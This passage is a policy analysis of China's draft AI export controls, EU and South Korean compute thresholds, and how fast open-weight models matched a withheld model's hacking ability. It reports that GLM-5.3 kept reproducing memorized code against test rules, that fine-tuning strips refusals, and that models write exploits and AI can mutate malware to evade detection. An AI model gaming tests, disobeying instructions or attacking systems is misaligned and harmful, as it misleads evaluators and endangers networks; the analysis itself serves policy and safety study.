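Timing causes more trouble for the ranking test, because a new model usually has no independent ranking on the day of its release. Releasing an open-weight model also exports it, so the weights are already public and outside the controls by the time outsiders have tested the model. The test will therefore seldom apply to an open release unless the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, as Moonshot did with K3.

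The ranking criterion fits closed models better. If ByteDance wanted to install a version of Doubao on a foreign customer's servers, users and testers might already have ranked the hosted version. Even then, the model's legal status could change during the negotiations. A model ranked eighth when talks began might have fallen to fifteenth by delivery because competitors had launched better ones, and it would then no longer need a licence on this ground.

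MOFCOM could fix most of this by naming the evaluations, counting each developer once and setting a date for the ranking. Companies seem to want such guidance. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at Dacheng who took part in consultations on an earlier version, told Yuyuan Tantian that people were now most concerned about whether clearer operating guidance would follow. They also said the ministries had adjusted some of the AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

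### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft prohibits the export of large models that companies train on Chinese “core data” and then offer as a service, and restricts the export of those trained on “important data”. Wallstreetcn confirms that both rules apply regardless of how many parameters the model has.

The terms "core data" and "important data" come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a broader, lower tier, and government departments and regions draw up their own catalogues of what it includes.

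Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, told Global Times that the export of “core large models” would be prohibited and that of “important large models” restricted. “Core” and “important” describe the models' training data rather than their capability. China would therefore prohibit the export of a mediocre model trained on secret records, but its strongest model could be exported with a licence if the developer had used only ordinary text.

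Such models are worth controlling because they can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to anyone who asks the right question. But the published wording sets no minimum amount, so taken literally, a few core documents among trillions of tokens would make a model unexportable. Developers collect much of their text automatically from the web and buy more from suppliers, so they may not know everything it contains. Officials who wanted to stop a particular release could more easily look for a reason in this rule than in the thresholds.

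### Agents, malicious code and hardware

The draft sets three thresholds for agents: breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, and using at least 200 tools. These are odd measures of ability. The number of tools, for example, depends partly on how many programs a customer connects to the agent. A developer could ship the software with a limit of 59 simultaneous agents and let customers raise it.

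Exporting an agent at this level requires a licence, and is prohibited if the agent serves specifically or mainly to run critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian explains this as a general principle that a technology's use determines how strictly the state controls it. An agent built for such work could also reveal how the systems it operates are organised.

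The draft prohibits the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and to mutate it, rewriting the code so that it still works but security software no longer recognises it. It restricts but does not prohibit the export of AI that helps find vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them. MOFCOM's spokesperson warned in the interview carried by CCTV News that attackers could use the prohibited technology against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it.

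This distinction works for specialised tools but is much harder to apply to a general model such as Mythos, whose hacking skill came from its general programming ability. If any model able to write malware counted as prohibited technology, China would have to ban the export of most of its good programming models. The separate licensing rule for large models suggests that the ministries do not intend this. They should make that explicit in the final catalogue, because otherwise officials could invoke the ban against almost any strong model.

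Among its other AI entries, the draft restricts designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes, advanced ways of packaging chips together, and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, including the fast links between them. It also restricts voice recognition that identifies a speaker.

### Exempt exports and automatic licences

MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the exemptions in more detail than the prohibitions. The controls do not cover hosted access to a restricted model, products made with a listed technology, or technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

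Some other exports need a licence but get it automatically. These are:

- open-source releases of AI technology
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad
- sending chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture
- joint research that uses foreign resources
- work on international technical standards

The exemption for chip manufacture is needed because a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip may need to send the design to a foreign factory to have it made. Requiring an ordinary licence for each design would slow the industry that China wants to build up.

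Moonshot's release of K3's weights did not put its unpublished training methods or data in the public domain. If the final entry for large models also covers these, Moonshot would presumably need a licence to sell them to a foreign company, even though anyone can download the finished model. Such a requirement would fit the government's efforts to keep engineers and start-ups in China.

The spokesperson also promised more convenience and support for exports between WAICO members that need the technology for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making, but named no particular type of licence. The promise could matter if, for example, a ministry in Kazakhstan wanted a private copy of a closed Chinese model, because the company installing it would otherwise have to go through an ordinary licence review.

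Yuyuan Tantian describes the Chinese standards as non-discriminatory, in contrast to American rules that treat countries differently. The thresholds apply equally to all destinations, but China offers favourable terms to WAICO members as a benefit to its partners. It has not paired these terms with a blacklist.

### Three models under the draft

Suppose first that a start-up in Hangzhou publishes a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training takes about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. The start-up needs no licence or registration unless the model reaches the top ten in an evaluation that MOFCOM considers mainstream. If the training text includes a hospital database that the health authorities classify as important data, the same model becomes restricted.

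The second case is a new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 itself is exempt because its weights are already public. A new model of that size would be restricted regardless of its training compute, but the developer's obligations would depend on how it supplies the model.

| What the developer does | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
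| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the rights to the model to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

If the developer installs the model at a bank in Malaysia before publishing the weights, officials can review the deal and refuse it. If it publishes the weights first, the bank can download them without a Chinese licence, and the developer can help with the installation as long as it transfers no other restricted technology. A developer whose foreign customer wants the model quickly would therefore have a reason to publish first.

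Until the final catalogue takes effect, the developer only has to register the open release or installation in advance. MiniMax has done this for some of its models. That does not prove the models were above a threshold, because companies assess their own models and a cautious company has good reason to register anyway because of the ranking test.

In the third case, a state-owned electricity company trains a small, 7-billion-parameter model on detailed records of how the national grid responds to faults. If the authorities class the records as core data and the company offers the model as a service, it can't export the model. It can't publish the weights either, because the automatic licence is for restricted technologies and the model is a prohibited one. Chinese engineers can still use the model, subject to the rules on secrecy.

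It is less clear whether the electricity company could let a foreign utility use the model through an API. MOFCOM's exclusion for hosted access refers specifically to restricted models. The ministry's general test is whether technology moves from inside China to outside, which suggests that hosted use of this model is not an export either. But a foreign customer could use queries to extract the records, so the authorities would probably block this access under China's data laws.

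The company could still publish a version of the model if it trained a new one without the grid records. Deleting the records after training would not be enough, because what the model learned from them is spread throughout its weights. It is less clear whether the company could train the new model on harmless-looking answers from the first. This method, called distillation, might carry over some of the sensitive knowledge even though the new model never saw a core document.

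### Will large open releases end?

The announcement alarmed many foreign users of Chinese models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke describes a fear that Beijing might cut off models that start-ups and research institutions around the world depend on. Reports that China would restrict models above two trillion parameters made a cutoff sound likely.

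The draft does not prohibit the open release of any model because of its size. Under the proposed terms, Moonshot could publish a successor to K3 ten times as large with an automatic licence. The ministries included an exemption for open source, which would have been unnecessary if they were banning large open releases. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stresses that in most cases export control does not mean an export ban, China Money Network reports.

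Thorbecke's own reading is more convincing. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so now. Before October, a company could publish a large model without telling MOFCOM. Under the final catalogue it would need a licence, even if officials normally grant it at once. The spokesperson said automatic licensing would “basically” allow export on declaration, which leaves some room for exceptions. The ministry could begin examining open releases case by case simply by changing the terms on which it grants these licences.

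MOFCOM has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list. The entry named no company and applied to every destination, but it meant that any sale including TikTok's algorithm needed Beijing's approval.

State-linked commentary from Yuyuan Tantian describes the system as a means of “targeted interception”, which would let regulators stop individual transfers that might endanger national security. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Chinese developers should still be able to expand abroad, while Beijing gets more oversight of what they transfer.

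Such a power is useful in trade negotiations even if the government never exercises it. The draft appeared a few weeks after China and the United States had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, took the draft as a sign that the truce was fragile and warned that Washington might respond with restrictions of its own. MOFCOM says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

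The experience of DeepSeek and MiniMax gives limited support to the view that the system is mostly paperwork for now. They completed a registration that the announcement gives officials no power to refuse. Nobody has yet applied for one of the new automatic licences, so the speed of the two registrations is little evidence of what will happen when a company wants to publish a model that worries the government.

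For other exports, the draft already goes beyond paperwork, because officials could refuse to let a company install a closed model at a foreign bank, sell its chip designs or transfer its training technology. In Global Times, an anonymous solar executive described the policy for the solar industry as “fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones”. The AI rules differ because they allow the export of even the most advanced model if the developer releases it to everyone. They are strictest with private transfers, which might give a foreign company an advantage over Chinese competitors.

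That suits a government mainly worried about losing valuable technology much better than one worried about misuse, because a criminal can do more harm with a published model than with one installed at a bank. Chen Bing's three tiers would have required a security assessment for frontier models, but the draft doesn't require one for an automatic licence. None of its three tests for large models measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a hospital. A developer could publish a dangerous model below all three thresholds without telling MOFCOM, and could publish one above them after filing a form.

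## The European Union and South Korea: duties above a threshold instead of a ban

The European Union and South Korea both let developers publish the weights of a model of any size, and neither controls who receives a model. They place safety duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. The EU's AI Act sets that amount at 10²⁵ operations, and a decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets it at 10²⁶.

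### What the EU excuses open models from

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. As a rough guide, the European Commission includes a model if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is excluded because it does only one thing. A specialised biology tool would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason, however dangerous it was.

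Developers have to comply once they make a model available in the EU, which includes uploading the weights to a public download site. The table is based on the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Excused | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
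| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | Does not apply | Required |

The exemption therefore removes little more than some paperwork. The Commission reasons that published weights already make a model fairly transparent but reveal little about its training data, so the two duties on copyright and training content remain.

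To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require large companies to negotiate separate terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must get a separate licence. The licence for Kimi K2 probably qualifies, since it requires only attribution from large businesses, which the guidelines allow. The guidelines also allow proportionate safety restrictions on use. A developer can sell optional services such as support, but loses the exemption if users have to buy them to get the model working.

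The exemption therefore covers open-weight models with permissive licences, not only fully open-source ones.

### The presumption at 10²⁵

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, because such abilities could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

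Developers must count the computing they use to generate private training data and to fine-tune the model before release. They may leave out failed experiments and the training of any larger model they distil. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model and publish a capable distilled version that stays below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might be above the threshold.

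A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, they may have to notify before training starts. According to recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to publish, because the necessary measures may be harder to carry out after publication.

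The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so a model that would have counted as advanced in 2024 might not in 2026. The developer must prove its case and cannot rely on its safeguards to do so. A model that could help someone attack a power grid still has systemic risk even if the developer has trained it to refuse.

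### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek R1 is well below the EU threshold. Training its base model, V3, took about a third of the threshold number of operations, and the reasoning training that followed took far fewer. R1's licence also meets the conditions for the exemption. DeepSeek therefore has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary of training content, and it has until 2 August 2027 to do so because it published R1 before 2 August 2025.

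Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. If it activates the same share of its parameters as V3, 154 billion of 2.8 trillion, Moonshot would have reached 10²⁵ operations after about 11 trillion training tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot would then have all the duties in the table's last column, regardless of the licence. It published the weights on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could begin imposing fines, but the duties had applied to new models for almost a year. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, so outsiders should be able to check whether K3 is on it.

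The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Collecting a fine from a Chinese start-up with no office in Europe could be difficult. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this would not affect existing copies.

### How the code of practice handles published weights

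Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice. Developers cannot supervise the copies of their models that other people run, so the code mainly calls for more work before release. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define levels of risk in advance, test the model, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise they must reduce the risk, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The chapter requires safeguards that suit the planned release and can withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. It suggests filtering the training data, giving access to vetted users first, and not publishing the weights initially.

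Those provisions are closer to a ban than the Act's reputation suggests. Fine-tuning can undo refusals, so a signatory that relied on refusals to keep a severe risk from its open model acceptable would have to withhold the weights. The developer makes that decision first, and the Commission can challenge it afterwards.

Under the code, developers can monitor a model after release without logging users' activity. They can collect feedback, pay people who find flaws, and search malware, software repositories and online forums for signs of misuse. They must also tell users and companies that modify the model how to report incidents.

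Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. A developer that hosts its model may learn this quickly from its logs. If a criminal runs downloaded weights on a private server, the developer may never find out, so the period may never start.

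The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them. The code also waives this duty for any model weaker than one that people can already download, much as the 2025 American rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

The rules leave a bigger gap for people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third as much computing as the original training took. For a model that took 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 9 × 10²⁴, nearly three times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes a version of K3 without safeguards would probably have no duties under these rules, though other laws might apply.

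### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged but postponed the Act's rules on AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

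On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how they had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their appeal suggests that enforcement had not yet gone much beyond questions.

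The AI Office is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's safety unit. The incident at Hugging Face in July showed how much the office depends on companies. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI could study what those models had done because it controlled them, whereas the developer of a downloaded model would have had much less to report.

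*EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reported in October that the EU was also testing Chinese open-weight models to find out what they could and couldn't do, as part of its work on cybersecurity. Regulators can test a model they can download without the developer's cooperation, but they need that cooperation to learn how much computing the training took. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists no Chinese model developer among its signatories.

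### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government sets by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is.

A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act has no counterpart to the EU's exemption for open models, but open developers have little need for one at this threshold.

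When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that they knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the criteria. This is surprising if only computing is considered, since Luong estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Either the ministry did not accept such outside estimates or the additional criteria ruled the model out. The penalties are also mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem.

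### A state-funded project to publish Korean models

The same ministry helps companies build open models. In August 2025 it chose five teams for its sovereign foundation model project, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The state supplies computing power, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop teams after periodic evaluations. The ministry wanted models that performed at least 95 percent as well as leading foreign ones. The teams agreed to release their models openly enough for other companies to use them commercially.

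The project ties public money to publication more directly than anything in China's national plans. But South Korea was paying for the ability to train a model as much as for the model itself, and the government also insisted that teams train their own weights. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter partly because its entry used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore, by contrast, built its national model on Qwen.

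SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold and 2 percent of the Korean one. To reach the Korean threshold with the same parameter counts, SK Telecom would need about 500 trillion tokens. The state's safety rules therefore did not apply to its open-release project in the first round.

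### Whether the thresholds have kept any model private

The figures for Kimi K3 below assume 30 trillion training tokens and two different shares of active parameters.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | Published | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Published | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
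| Kimi K3 | Published | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Published | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

No documented case shows a developer keeping weights private because of either threshold. This is only weak evidence that the thresholds have no such effect, because a company that decided against publishing would have little reason to explain why.

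The nearest example is Meta, which said in July 2024 that it would withhold its models that handle images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its later licences for such models denied rights to people and companies based there. But Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on users' posts, a matter of privacy law. The restriction also covered a model with only 11 billion parameters, far too small for its training to reach 10²⁵ operations with the amount of text Meta was using.

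Meta also refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The French developer Mistral nevertheless signed the code. In South Korea, complaints were more about readiness. A survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, found in December 2025 that nearly all the AI start-ups it asked had no plan for complying with the new law.

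Some safety experts also want the EU threshold to change. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a revision, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

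Raising the threshold to South Korea's level would let the AI Office concentrate on a few companies, but it would probably also exempt every open-weight model in the table from the safety duties. The chairs suggested other ways to narrow the rules, including capability tests and a quick procedure for developers to show that a model is not at the frontier. These are better for open weights than a higher threshold, since a published model can be dangerous without being expensive to train, but they would also require more staff. The groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the AI Office itself to check developers' computing figures and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what companies declare.

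## How soon open-weight models followed a withheld one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. On 28 August, 143 days later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

### What Mythos could do in April

One of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) two tests of Mythos Preview used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

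The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment. Both networks are easier targets than a well-run real one, because nobody defends them and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

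OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model, matched some of these results the same month. It passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cautions that both models were close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Harder tests published later showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, the ability that was Anthropic's main reason for withholding it.

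### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, ten weeks after the Mythos announcement. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that tests by the security company Semgrep put its ability to find flaws in roughly the same range as that of Anthropic's restricted model. This is less surprising because researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out.

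GLM-5.2 did much worse at attacking a whole network. The table gives results on The Last Ones, all with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, selected users | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026, open-weight | 11 | None reported |
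| Kimi K3 | July 2026, open-weight | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models in July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, so the average number of steps is better evidence. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

The figures for K3 come from CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed the model jointly with AISI in July. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack and earns partial credit for stages such as crashing the program. At the highest stage, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine.

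K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 did not reach the highest stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. So in July, the strongest open-weight model could sometimes take over a small undefended network but could not do what had most worried Anthropic about Mythos.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave access to selected partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. The delay gave Z.ai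 time to test its safeguards but left software companies very little time to fix the flaws.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Chance alone could account for the difference. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent.

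Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people see open ones as dangerous, but the American government's testers at CAISI reached a similar conclusion. In September they found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model they had evaluated and about four months behind the American frontier, which points back to Mythos Preview in April. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

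GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's Mythos, but closed models had improved since then. In CAISI's July tests, the best of them had already reached the highest stage on about half of ExploitBench's flaws. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 12 and 14 percent, because the two organisations may have run the benchmark differently.

Most forecasts had expected an open-weight model comparable to Mythos to arrive later. In early June, Anthropic said it expected many developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In late July, The Strategist cited estimates that a Chinese developer could be as little as four months from a Mythos equivalent, which would have meant November at the earliest. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model, within a month of that article and less than three months after Anthropic's forecast.

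### Why measurements of the lag differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from four months to ten.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
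| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, CAISI | Cyber, mainly short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the simplest method. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar success rate, and counted the months between their releases. CAISI combines several benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so that solving a hard task counts for more. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, for example a 91 percent chance where the weaker model has 50 percent. CAISI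 then looks up when the best American models had the same score. Epoch AI also compares models on a combined index of cyber benchmarks.

Much of the variation in the lag comes from which ability is measured. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in general ability but only five on short cyber tasks. The gap is wider again on long attacks, because a model has to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with many dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but that closed models had begun to make similar progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

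The two estimates for GLM-5.3 at the bottom of the table probably agree. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which means late March or April. CAISI reached the same period by counting back four months from August. The figure in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is therefore the age of the matched capability in October, and that age increases until someone releases a stronger open model.

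These figures all understate the gap between developers because they leave out the time a developer has a model before announcing it. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time, since it ran thousands of tests on the model before the announcement. For public safety, though, the important dates are when outsiders learned of the danger and when anyone could download a comparable model.

Some open-weight models' scores may also overstate their abilities. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code memorized from training, which could reveal where the program had been changed. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so this alone is not a reason to discount GLM-5.3's results.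 But ExploitBench uses public flaws, and a model trained in the summer of 2026 has had more opportunity to be trained on them and their fixes than one finished in the spring.

However, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not look for the settings at which they perform best. It also warned in July that a lag of four to seven months, measured against models from before April, did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 made most of that jump within the same interval.

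### Research, cheaper training and distillation

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and “every gain comes from post-training”, according to the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to carry out tasks. It suits programming well because a computer can automatically test whether the model has written or repaired a program correctly, and the training algorithm can then make successful approaches more likely. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months, without paying again for the expensive first stage of training.

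Z.ai called the model's cyber skills “emergent” and said they had advanced faster than it expected. Anthropic had similarly said that Mythos's hacking ability grew out of general improvements in programming. If both accounts are right, any developer that makes its model much better at programming will eventually make it good at hacking too. Withholding Mythos could not prevent this, since every serious developer was already working to improve its models' programming.

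Published research helps other developers catch up faster. Developers describe their training methods in papers, and Chinese companies in particular build on one another's models. A benchmark can also help, because a public set of flaws with automatic scoring shows a developer where its model falls short. Competitors also learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could reach this level.

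Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed shortcut. It works because a model learns more from a good worked example than from many failed attempts of its own. It can also be cheap. For example, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total, would cost $125,000 at $25 per million tokens. The developer still needs a capable base model and must pay to train it on the answers, but avoids much of the trial and error.

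The evidence that Chinese developers do this on a large scale is suggestive. American officials and Anthropic have accused them of it, and Kimi K3 has called itself Claude. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers can show that one model learned from another, but not how much of its ability came that way. Measuring that would require the developer's training records, or at least the closed model provider's logs of users and their prompts.

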